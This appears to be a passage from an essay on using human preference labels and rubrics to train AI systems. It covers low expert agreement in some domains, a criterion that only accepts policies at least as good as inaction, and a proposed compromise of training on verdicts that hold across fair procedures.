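Unfortunately, preferences seem easiest to replace where people already agree most. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, kappa between experts was 0.50 for law and regulation and 0.48 for science and technology, but only 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts. Fact checks are less useful in those last two areas. Using rubrics instead doesn't avoid the problem if a model learns to write them from preference labels, as in that study.

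A developer could instead accept a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction under every set of preferences the person might have. Kanwal and Tran describe this criterion, which comes from Carroll and co-authors. Inaction always meets it, so a developer who followed it would often do nothing. A chatbot has no neutral way to do nothing, since refusing to discuss Kanye is also a response, and some users would find it evasive.

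A workable compromise is to train on verdicts that hold under all the procedures the developer considers fair, and to aim for equal scores where the verdict flips. Equal scores are only an approximation, for the same reason as with incomparable answers, but they avoid pushing the system towards whichever answer one procedure favoured. For the role-model question, the system could keep both kinds of answer, or it could ask whether the user wants an assessment or a summary of the arguments. If the developer counted an unfair procedure as fair, they would usually lose some training signal rather than reverse a ranking.
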